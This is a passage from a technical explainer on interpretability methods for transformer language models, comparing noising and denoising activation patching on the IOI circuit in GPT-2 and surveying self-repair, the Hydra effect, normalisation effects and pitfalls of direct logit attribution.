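The formula comes from comparing the change in Ψ along two opposite sides of the parallelogram. The denoising score is the change as the stream moves by δ_M from the corrupted corner. The noising score is the change along the opposite side, which starts at the corrupted corner plus δ_B. The two scores differ only if the slope of Ψ in the head's direction changes as the stream moves by δ_B, and a second derivative measures that change.

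For example, suppose the stream has a single entry, Ψ(z) = z², the corrupted stream is 0, δ_M is 1 and δ_B is 2. The denoising score is 1² − 0² = 1, and the noising score is 3² − 2² = 5. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which is the difference between the scores.

So the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram. It is zero if the head's output is the same on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if the effects of changing the head's output and changing the bypass add up, as they do when the later layers are linear in that region. The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, and the usual transformer operations, including softmax, layer normalisation and GELU, are smooth.

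Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched activation of six heads gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6. For small changes, a head's two scores also grow in proportion to δ_M, so a smaller δ_M shrinks the scores along with the interaction and barely reduces the difference between the scores relative to their size. That relative difference is small only if δ_B or the curvature is small.

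Curvature also affects the accuracy of estimates in a related experiment that runs two models on the same prompt. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, copies activations from a fine-tuned model into the model it came from. The treatment is the fine-tuning, and swapping one component's activation measures the pure indirect effect of fine-tuning through that component. Asiaee estimates the effect of a swap as the score's sensitivity to the component times the change in its activation, and proves that the error is at most half the largest curvature times the squared size of the change.

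### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers mostly use patching scores to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank all the attention heads in a model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
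| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One word changes, as in Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
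| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model reads that an event lasted from one year to another in the same century, and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the two prompts are, since similar prompts keep δ_M and δ_B small. The two IOI results from GPT-2 small support this best because they differ only in the corruption. The explanation also fits Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb that denoising tends to find too little and noising too much, and that narrower changes to the prompt reduce both problems. But textual similarity is only a rough guide. The greater-than prompts differ in two digits and the gender-bias prompts in one word, yet both show much less agreement than IOI with swapped names.

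They use the same argument to explain why Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction, since changing "she" to "he" barely affects the model. Their own correlation of 0.603 on a gender-bias task suggests this agreement was not very robust. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Vig and colleagues copied attention weights and fitted a line to the scores. A few large effects can make a line fit well even when the order of the many small ones is close to random. A low rank correlation is therefore easy to overinterpret, because it gives useless heads as much weight as important ones.

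The problem hardly arises on a popular type of benchmark built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer with known parts. Researchers can therefore check whether a method finds the right parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

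The compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when one operation combines the patched component's output with something else that the corruption changes, such as when it compares two counts. Good results on these models therefore don't show that a method can handle interactions of the size found in GPT-2.

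### Name movers and the heads before them

Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small to examine single heads. They paired 1,000 IOI prompts with prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names. The table lists the scores, in logits, of about half the circuit's heads, along with each head's rank among all 144 heads in the model, from most positive score to most negative.

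| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank, denoising | Rank, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 | 7 | 4 |
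| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |

Copying L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run raises "Mary" over "John" by 2.575, more than copying any other head's output does. Putting L9H9's corrupted output into the clean run lowers that difference by only 0.294, and eleven other heads have a larger effect. The interaction cancels 89 per cent of the pure effect measured in the corrupted run.

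We can't tell from the scores alone which later components are responsible, but L10H7 is a likely one because it suppresses a predicted name only if the text already contains it. A sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie doesn't contain "Mary", so L10H7 should not suppress that name when we patch L9H9's output into it. If so, some of the negative interaction comes from L10H7 suppressing "Mary" only on the clean prompt, which produces the same scores as a backup component would.

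L9H6 is a more extreme case. It has the second-highest denoising score, but noising it improves the model's performance on the task by 0.473, because the later components more than make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda had expected important heads to remain detectable despite backup, because compensation is usually incomplete. They cite an estimate that it makes up for about 0.7 of a component's contribution, which leaves 0.3 to measure. Ranking heads by noising score would put L9H6 near the bottom. Ranking them by the absolute size of the score would put it ninth, but it would appear to be a head that harms the answer.

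The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. L5H5, L3H0 and L4H11 have denoising scores of almost exactly zero, while noising them lowers the logit difference by between 0.45 and 1.08. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no name repeats in the corrupted prompt, so these heads have nothing to detect. The near-zero scores also follow almost directly from the choice of prompt. Suppose that restoring L5H5 leads the later heads to treat Alice as the repeated name. The name movers may then attend to Bob instead of Alice, but neither name enters into the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Restoring L5H5 therefore can't help much, because the correct name isn't in the prompt for the name movers to attend to.

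L8H6, which passes this signal on, has the highest noising score of all 144 heads and a denoising score just below zero. The other three S-inhibition heads have higher denoising scores, from 0.13 to 0.25, but interaction makes up most of their noising scores too.

The negative name movers come last in both rankings, so either method would identify them as harmful. L10H7's positive interaction means it does less harm on the clean prompt than its denoising score suggests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret a negative pure effect with a positive interaction as a sign of a harmful mechanism that other heads partly counteract. The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from L10H7, because L11H10's interaction is only 0.021.

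### What each ranking misses

In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' full table, 19 of the circuit's 26 heads rank in the top 26 by noising, and 14 do by denoising. The noising top 26 includes all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but omits L9H6 and several backup heads. The denoising top 26 includes all three name movers and seven of the eight backup heads, but omits L8H6 and all of those nine earlier heads except L5H5, which ranks 19th.

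The two lists together contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. Both miss L10H7, L11H10 and the backup head L11H2, which all reduce the intact model's preference for the right answer. Combining the lists also brings in up to 19 heads from outside the circuit, some of which may matter too, since Wang and colleagues set the circuit's boundary partly by an arbitrary cut-off.

For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs is larger than the average score. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are precise, but they may describe individual sentences poorly.

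Choosing prompts on which the two rankings agree does not solve the problem. With swapped names, the interaction almost disappears, but none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second under noising with unrelated names. Zhang and Nanda found that their denoising results also depended on how they corrupted the prompt. They detected one of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. They suggest that different corruptions trace different information through the model.

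### AND gates and OR gates

Two years before Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Heimersheim and Nanda explained the gap between noising and denoising with two logic gates. Suppose that components A and B feed a third component, C, and that both are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. If C needs both of them (an AND gate), noising either one switches C off, while denoising only one achieves nothing. If C needs at least one of them (an OR gate), denoising either one switches C on, while noising only one achieves nothing. Chen and colleagues later added the case where C is the sum of its inputs, which they call an ADDER gate. In terms of the mediated interaction, the gates look like this:

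| C | Noising score of A | Denoising score of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda associate AND gates with components that depend on each other in series, and OR gates with redundant ones, such as backup heads. They describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

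Their hypothetical circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", shows that a late component can get a high denoising score, and so count as "sufficient", without being able to do the task alone. One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron then recognises the pair. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head does not help, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words.

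Chen and colleagues used the gates to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different necessary functions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme on models whose circuits may change in later training. If one search is less strict than the other and keeps more connections, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. Chen and colleagues introduced a score to detect this mismatch.

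The gates describe some of the IOI heads quite well. L5H5 behaves like an input to an AND gate, because noising it does a lot of damage and denoising it has almost no effect. L9H9 is close to an input to an OR gate. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interactions of the same sign can come from different relationships. L10H7 has a positive interaction, like an input to an AND gate, but it does harm in both experiments, and more under denoising. L9H6 doesn't fit either, because removing a helpful input can never raise the output of an AND, OR or ADDER gate.

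A head with a negative interaction is not necessarily a spare for the name movers. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have negative interactions, but in experiments that patched several heads together, these three mattered about as much with the name movers removed as with them present. The interaction in a single head's score is with the whole bypass, so it does not identify any particular partner. It also depends on the pair of prompts as well as the head, so a head that looks like part of an AND gate with unrelated names may not look like one with swapped names.

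### Interpreting a low or high score

L9H9's low noising score reflects what the rest of the model does on the clean prompt, so the head is a counterexample to *HydraHead*'s claim that a negligible change after noising indicates a dispensable component. The low score supports only the narrower conclusion that the intact model can lose this one head on these prompts without much damage. It does not justify leaving the head out of an explanation of how the model normally produces the answer, or removing it together with others. *HydraHead* also describes the other components as staying at their clean values, which is true of freezing but not of ordinary noising, where later components recompute.

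A low noising score with a high denoising score suggests that the rest of the model is masking the component. If both scores are low, the component probably carries little of the difference between the two prompts, although it may still be essential to something the prompts share.

When the noising score is high and the denoising score is low, the component's effect depends on the activations in the rest of the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports this pattern for attention layers 24 and 21 across 71 pairs of prompts, and interprets the layers as more necessary than sufficient. This means each layer interacts positively with the rest of the model. The paper ranks components by the average of the two scores, which credits each component with half of its interaction. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it gives a component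 with scores of 1 and 0 the same rank as one with scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

The same clean and corrupted runs can be used for every component, so computing both scores instead of one takes only one more run per component for each pair of prompts.

A patch can also produce a high denoising score by damaging the model. With swapped names, the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, with a logit difference of about −3.55. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only makes the model less certain will also raise this number. If the damage brought the logit difference to zero, the component would seem to have restored half of the 7.1-logit gap between the two prompts without contributing anything to the right answer. They recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately, because a genuine restoration should raise the score of the right name, not just lower that of the wrong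 one.

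## Experiments that remove one component and let the rest respond

Patching scores depend on a matched pair of prompts, whereas ablation needs only one prompt and a replacement for the component's output, so researchers can use it on ordinary text as well as on tasks like IOI. Researchers usually run the model undisturbed first and calculate how much the component's output adds to the answer's logit. They then ablate the component, let the later components recompute, and record how far the logit falls.

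If nothing later in the model depended on the component, the two numbers would be equal. McGrath and colleagues expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, since an ablation might also break later components that rely on the missing output. In their experiments, the second number was smaller for most layers and prompts.

### Why the two measurements differ

Let cⱼ be the output of component j at the last token, counting the embedding as a component. Let w be the answer's row of the matrix U, and let S be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. The clean logit is

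logit = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) · w / S

Suppose we replace the output of component k with c̃ₖ but keep S and all the other outputs at their clean values. The other terms cancel, and the logit changes by

DE = (c̃ₖ − cₖ) · w / S

The direct effect (DE) is a natural direct effect if the component is the treatment and everything after it is a mediator, because each mediator keeps the value it would have had without the ablation. If the ablation replaces the component's output with zero, DE is the component's direct logit attribution with its sign reversed. Researchers can compute DE without running a model with frozen parts, because the frozen terms cancel.

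In an actual ablation, the later components produce new outputs and the normalisation arrives at a new factor S̃. The change in the logit is now the component's total effect:

TE = (c̃₁ + … + c̃ₙ) · w / S̃ − (c₁ + … + cₙ) · w / S

Components that come before k have the same output in both runs. If the normalisation factor also stayed the same, subtracting the direct effect would leave

TE − DE = the sum, over all later components j, of (c̃ⱼ − cⱼ) · w / S

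The gap between the two measurements is therefore the change in what the later components add to the answer's logit. A researcher can find which of them responded by computing each one's direct logit attribution in both runs and taking the difference.

Comparing a component's direct and total effects is informative only at the last token. A component's output at an earlier token can reach the answer only through a later attention head, so its direct effect is zero.

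### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ran this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. They measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged the effects over 15 other prompts for each ablation.

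In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the top token. The other attention layers barely changed. Several MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers named the phenomenon the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

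To measure the whole response, they defined the compensatory effect of an ablation:

CE = sum of ΔDE over later attention layers + sum of ΔDE over later MLP layers

Here ΔDE is what a layer adds directly to the logit in the ablated run minus what it adds in the clean run. When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the second sum includes the MLP layer that follows it in the same block. CE is the right-hand side of the equation for TE − DE above, so it also has no term for the normalisation.

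For each attention layer, they then fitted a line across all the prompts, predicting the compensatory effect from the layer's direct effect. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was recovered. On prompts where layer 23 contributed more, later layers compensated more. The slope of the line measures the fraction recovered. It was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, and at the middle layers the response restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Ablating a middle layer that directly contributed 2 logits would therefore cause a net loss of about 0.6 logits.

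The relationship did not hold near the start or end of the model. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect even though the layer had almost no direct effect, because later layers used its output. The last layers had direct effects, but few layers came after them to respond to the ablation.

After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for more of the response than changes in MLP layers. By layer 22 the MLP response had become more predictive, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that suppressed the top token less. The study's strongest correlation therefore comes from a layer where other attention layers hardly compensated, which makes the Hydra a poor image for it. The result resembles the small erasure network more than the backup network. McGrath and colleagues drew the same distinction with two toy models, but the compensatory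 effect and the 70 per cent figure both combine the two kinds of response.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of output. Subtracting the average logit removes changes that all tokens share, but not changes that only the top token and its closest alternatives share. If an MLP layer starts suppressing all plausible sports less, the logit of "baseball" rises even though the model has become no better at choosing baseball over other sports. Measuring the difference between the logits of "baseball" and another plausible sport would exclude this shared increase.

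### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on samples of the text that models train on. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and its replacement contributes nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

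The meaning of self-repair's sign depends on the sign of the head's direct effect. When a head with a positive direct effect has negative self-repair, ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by more than that direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not analyze it. For a head that lowers the correct token's logit, self-repair is negative when later components compensate for the ablation.

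Rushing and Nanda's main experiment covered every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data. Averaged over all the tokens, for many heads, removing the head reduced the model's performance by less than the head had directly contributed. Most heads do little on most tokens, so they also looked at the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair on these tokens too, for many later-layer heads in several models of different sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete.

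Self-repair varies widely across tokens. In Pythia-410M, heads L22H11 and L20H6 are both self-repaired on average, but the effect of ablating them on individual tokens ranges from a loss far larger than the average to a gain. Some ablations improve the prediction even though the head was supporting the right token. For L20H14, which has sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token has no clear relationship to the loss from ablating the head. McGrath and colleagues' finding that compensation closely tracks the direct effect at layer 23 therefore doesn't hold for single heads in general. Dividing every ablation score by a fixed correction factor, such as 0.3, would not recover the direct effects.

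Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that this compensation will interfere with finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in their measured effects will usually leave them above a cut-off. They worry more about borderline components and about narrow tasks on which the compensation is complete. In IOI, the compensation for removing the name movers is complete or close to it.

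### Self-repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Each block of this model runs its attention heads and MLP layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond when one of those heads is removed.

Let r be the clean residual stream, and let ΔH be the change in it when we replace the output of a last-layer head. The new logit is

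new logit = (r + ΔH) · w / S̃

Since r · w / S is the clean logit and ΔH · w / S is ΔDE, this equals (S/S̃) · (logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S̃ − 1) · logit + (S/S̃) · ΔDE

If we also subtract ΔDE, we get the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S̃ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

This is positive when the remaining logit is positive and S̃ is smaller than S, so that the normalisation divides by less after the ablation. S is proportional to the length of the residual stream. A head that strongly supports the right token usually writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing its output shortens the stream. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way and doesn't restore the length.

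Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S̃ is 1.02. The self-repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so the ablation lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the self-repair would be 0.02 × 9.9, or about 0.2, and the logit would rise by 0.1. Self-repair depends on the whole remaining logit and hardly at all on the head's contribution. This alone may explain some of the noise between tokens and some of the cases in which an ablation raises the correct token's logit. The formula also suggests that the normalisation's effect was only about a tenth of a logit when L9H9 was deleted in the opening example because the logit difference being rescaled was only about 3.

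Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of the change for head L11H2 in Pythia-160M. Among the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, S/S̃ was above 1 for 91 per cent when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, 99 per cent when they replaced it with the head's average, and 100 per cent when they replaced it with zero. Setting an output to zero can change the length of the residual stream considerably. For one last-layer head in the same model, doing so could raise the correct logit even on tokens where the head had been contributing positively to that logit.

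A general estimate of normalisation's share of self-repair comes from adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers after a head is ablated, then attributing the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. In many layers of several models, this remainder averaged about 30 per cent of the ablated head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda recommend treating that figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a measurement of its size. Dividing by a direct effect close to zero produces enormous percentages, so they kept only the top 2 per cent of tokens by direct effect and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent. They note that an average of 30 per cent could therefore mean that normalisation more than made up for the head on 30 per cent of tokens and did nothing on the others. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair,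 which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1 logit, later parts restore 0.6 logits, and normalisation accounts for 0.3 of those 0.6 logits, normalisation's share is 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

Later work supports the view that normalisation matters. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the varying factor S in GPT-2 models with a constant while continuing to train them. They compared direct logit attribution with a direct effect measured by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed by 49 per cent of the average size of the measured effect. The discrepancy was 58 per cent in a version that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. It was zero in the version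 without normalisation, as it must be when the last step is linear. The 49 per cent figure is more informative, but it counts errors in both directions, so we can't tell from it how much of the discrepancy is repair.

The two papers also define the direct effect differently. Baroni and colleagues include the normalisation's response in it, whereas Rushing and Nanda calculate it with S held fixed and count the response as self-repair. Under Baroni and colleagues' definition, there would be no self-repair in Pythia-1B's last layer.

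Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation for its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, and sometimes for an exaggerated version of that value. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined in three models. This seems to contradict Rushing and Nanda, but Ahmad and colleagues did not delete anything, and their swaps need not shorten the residual stream and can lengthen it. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletions, and they recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed in any experiment that deletes a component.

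### Neurons that stop opposing

McGrath and colleagues traced much of the compensation to MLP layers that suppressed the top token less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible and called the mechanism anti-erasure, because removing a component also removes the later erasure of its output.

One experiment ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which the final MLP layer compensated most. For each token, it then identified the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose most. This neuron usually lowered that logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer's total would have hidden the neuron's negative contribution, because the layer as a whole almost always raised the logit.

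A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of head L30H8's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

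These results come from picking the largest of thousands of changes after the fact, which would turn up some large ones even if the response were spread across many neurons. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 per cent of the neurons in the final layer barely respond, while the other 40 per cent change by small amounts that partly cancel out. The changes in the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's entire self-repair. In Llama-7B, only the strongest compensator was an eraser on average, so reduced opposition doesn't explain all of the layer's response.

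Attention heads can do the same thing, as L10H7 does in the IOI circuit. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation because it varies so much across tokens and heads. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that one fixed coupling between components accounts for self-repair.

### When direct logit attribution misleads

In all these experiments, the loss from an ablation looks too small compared with the component's direct effect. But the direct effect may be a misleading standard. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer, whose large direct contributions had little to do with the model's predictions.

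They followed the output of this head, L0H2, through the residual stream. To measure how much of vector b is present in vector a, they used the projection ratio, a · b / ‖b‖², which is 1 if a contains b in full and 0 if it contains none of it. On 300 samples of training text, the projection ratio of the residual stream onto L0H2's output stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1 and dropped nearly to 0 in the attention part of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7 per cent of what L0H2 had written.

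Opposite directions alone would not prove that these heads were reacting to L0H2, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the part of the six heads' input that determines what they copy, leaving everything else in place. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 in the normal run to 0.91, which shows that most of the erasure depended on L0H2.

Direct logit attribution assigns L0H2 a contribution for output that is no longer present when the model makes its prediction, and assigns the six later heads a matching contribution of the opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

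Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which the model's top prediction was a token that L0H2 appeared to support. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". By direct logit attribution, L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead of the prompt, its apparent support for "bottom" stayed about the same, while the same substitution drastically changed the scores of the four other heads with the highest attributions. L0H2 writes in that direction whatever the text is about, rather than using the cupboard sentence to predict "bottom", and later heads remove most of what it writes.

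An experimenter who set L0H2 to zero would see a large direct effect and a much smaller total effect, and might report that the model had repaired the loss of an important head. Rushing and Nanda's formula partly avoids this mistake because it uses the change in the direct effect. Replacing L0H2's output with its output on other text would hardly change the direct effect, so the formula would give little to repair. Rushing and Nanda often take the shortcut of plotting the original direct effect instead of the change, which would not prevent the mistake because it assumes that the replacement contributes roughly nothing.

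Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and chose their four tokens because the head's output pointed towards them. Their example therefore shows what can happen, but not how often. They advise testing a head on prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution averages out, and checking direct logit attribution against activation patching.

### Why models might compensate

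Language models do not lose attention heads in ordinary use, so the ability to function without them looks like a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues remark. Some responses to ablation do not require this ability. If the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, normalisation amplifies whatever remains. A later component that erases the ablated component's output also stops doing so once that output is gone. It is harder to explain why a head or layer would contribute more after the ablation than before.

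Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds when they found that normalisation contributes to it. An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and training does not select for sensible behaviour in such states. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other instances of self-repair are also side effects of ablation, but they have a derivation only for normalisation.

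An ablation can be compared with a control that disturbs the model by the same amount without removing anything in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) makes this comparison in image classifiers. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a change to the residual stream. The control adds the same change with its entries shuffled, so it has the same size but no longer matches what the block computed. On 50,000 images, the shuffled change lowered the smallest MambaVision model's accuracy about as much as the real ablation did, with an average difference within 0.05 percentage points. The method can detect larger differences, because in DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls.

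Kousar and Zia found that removing a single block from MambaVision lowered performance by less than half a point on average, so there was little damage to explain. When they removed every block of one type at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual losses, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks caused. How well the blocks can compensate for one another therefore depends on what they compute, not just on the size of the disturbance. The experiment used vision models and did not compare direct with total effects, but the shuffled control would work equally well for attention heads in a language model.

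Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout causes self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout or any related technique that skips whole layers. Dropout could still add to self-repair in models trained with it, such as GPT-2. Settling this would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

McGrath and colleagues suggest a substitute they call "natural dropout". A training update may occasionally break a component, and a network that tolerates such failures would learn more steadily. They present this as conjecture and do not test it.

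A network may learn to tolerate damage without encountering any in training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. The ten-layer model still got half of its answers right when 40 per cent of the numbers were blanked out or altered. After further training on damaged sequences, it could do so with 90 per cent of the numbers damaged, and it lost almost no accuracy on intact sequences. Removing all eight heads of one layer had little effect, on average, on recovery from damaged input. Garg and Beck point out that recovering from a damaged input is a different problem from recovering from an ablation. A damaged sequence still contains redundant evidence about the rule, whereas an ablated head may have been the only one performing its function.

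Under the **iterative inference** hypothesis, each layer updates the prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. Earlier layers write a signal that the job needs doing, and the first capable head does it and writes a signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If an experimenter removes the first head, the original signal is still in the stream and a later head responds to it. The hypothesis predicts this backup even if the model was never trained to cope with damage, because the later head responds to an unfinished prediction in the same way with or without an ablation.

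Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, so they are not purely reserves. When given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, these heads began to copy names in the IOI task as well. In GPT-2 medium, adding head L21H1's own output to its input reduced the head's contribution, and adding more reduced it further, as we would expect if the output also signals that the job is done. But other heads reinforced themselves. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. Circuits whose parts work in a fixed order, like the S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them, are hard to reconcile with a series of interchangeable corrections.

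Layers correct one another even in models that have not been intervened on. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the directions of different layers' outputs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families tested, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer immediately before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on, so the models learn it, and their architecture alone does not produce it.

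Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received. The opposition grew almost in proportion when they increased the amount and shrank when they reduced it. When they removed the output completely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the same direction as the missing output instead. These results resemble both anti-erasure and backup, and they fit the idea that a layer corrects whatever is in the stream.

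This opposition is not the general cause of self-repair. It is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, whereas Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of direct effects mainly in later layers. It is also absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, and from Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because both designs use dropout. If so, dropout discourages this form of correction, whereas the original explanation for backup heads would lead us to expect dropout to encourage it.

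Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports it in models that make predictions from tables of data. After the experimenters skipped, repeated or swapped layers, accuracy often fell sharply at the next layer and then recovered over the layers that followed. In one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), accuracy typically did not recover from damage to the early layers. That result is consistent with iterative inference if the early layers build the representation that later ones refine, but it is equally consistent with any account in which later layers cannot replace what the early ones supply.

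## Experiments that hold later components fixed

To measure how a later component's response to an ablation affects the model's answer, the experimenter has to prevent that response by freezing the component. Comparing each later component's contribution before and after the ablation suggests which components responded, but it doesn't show how each response affected the answer. For example, a rise of 0.3 in one head's contribution may lower another head's by the same amount, and a list of changes would not show that the first caused the second.

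Freezing can also show which components are directly connected. Suppose A affects B, and B affects C. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that we can't determine from ordinary patching whether A also feeds into C directly. Path patching tests this by letting a change in one component reach only a chosen receiver.

### Path patching step by step

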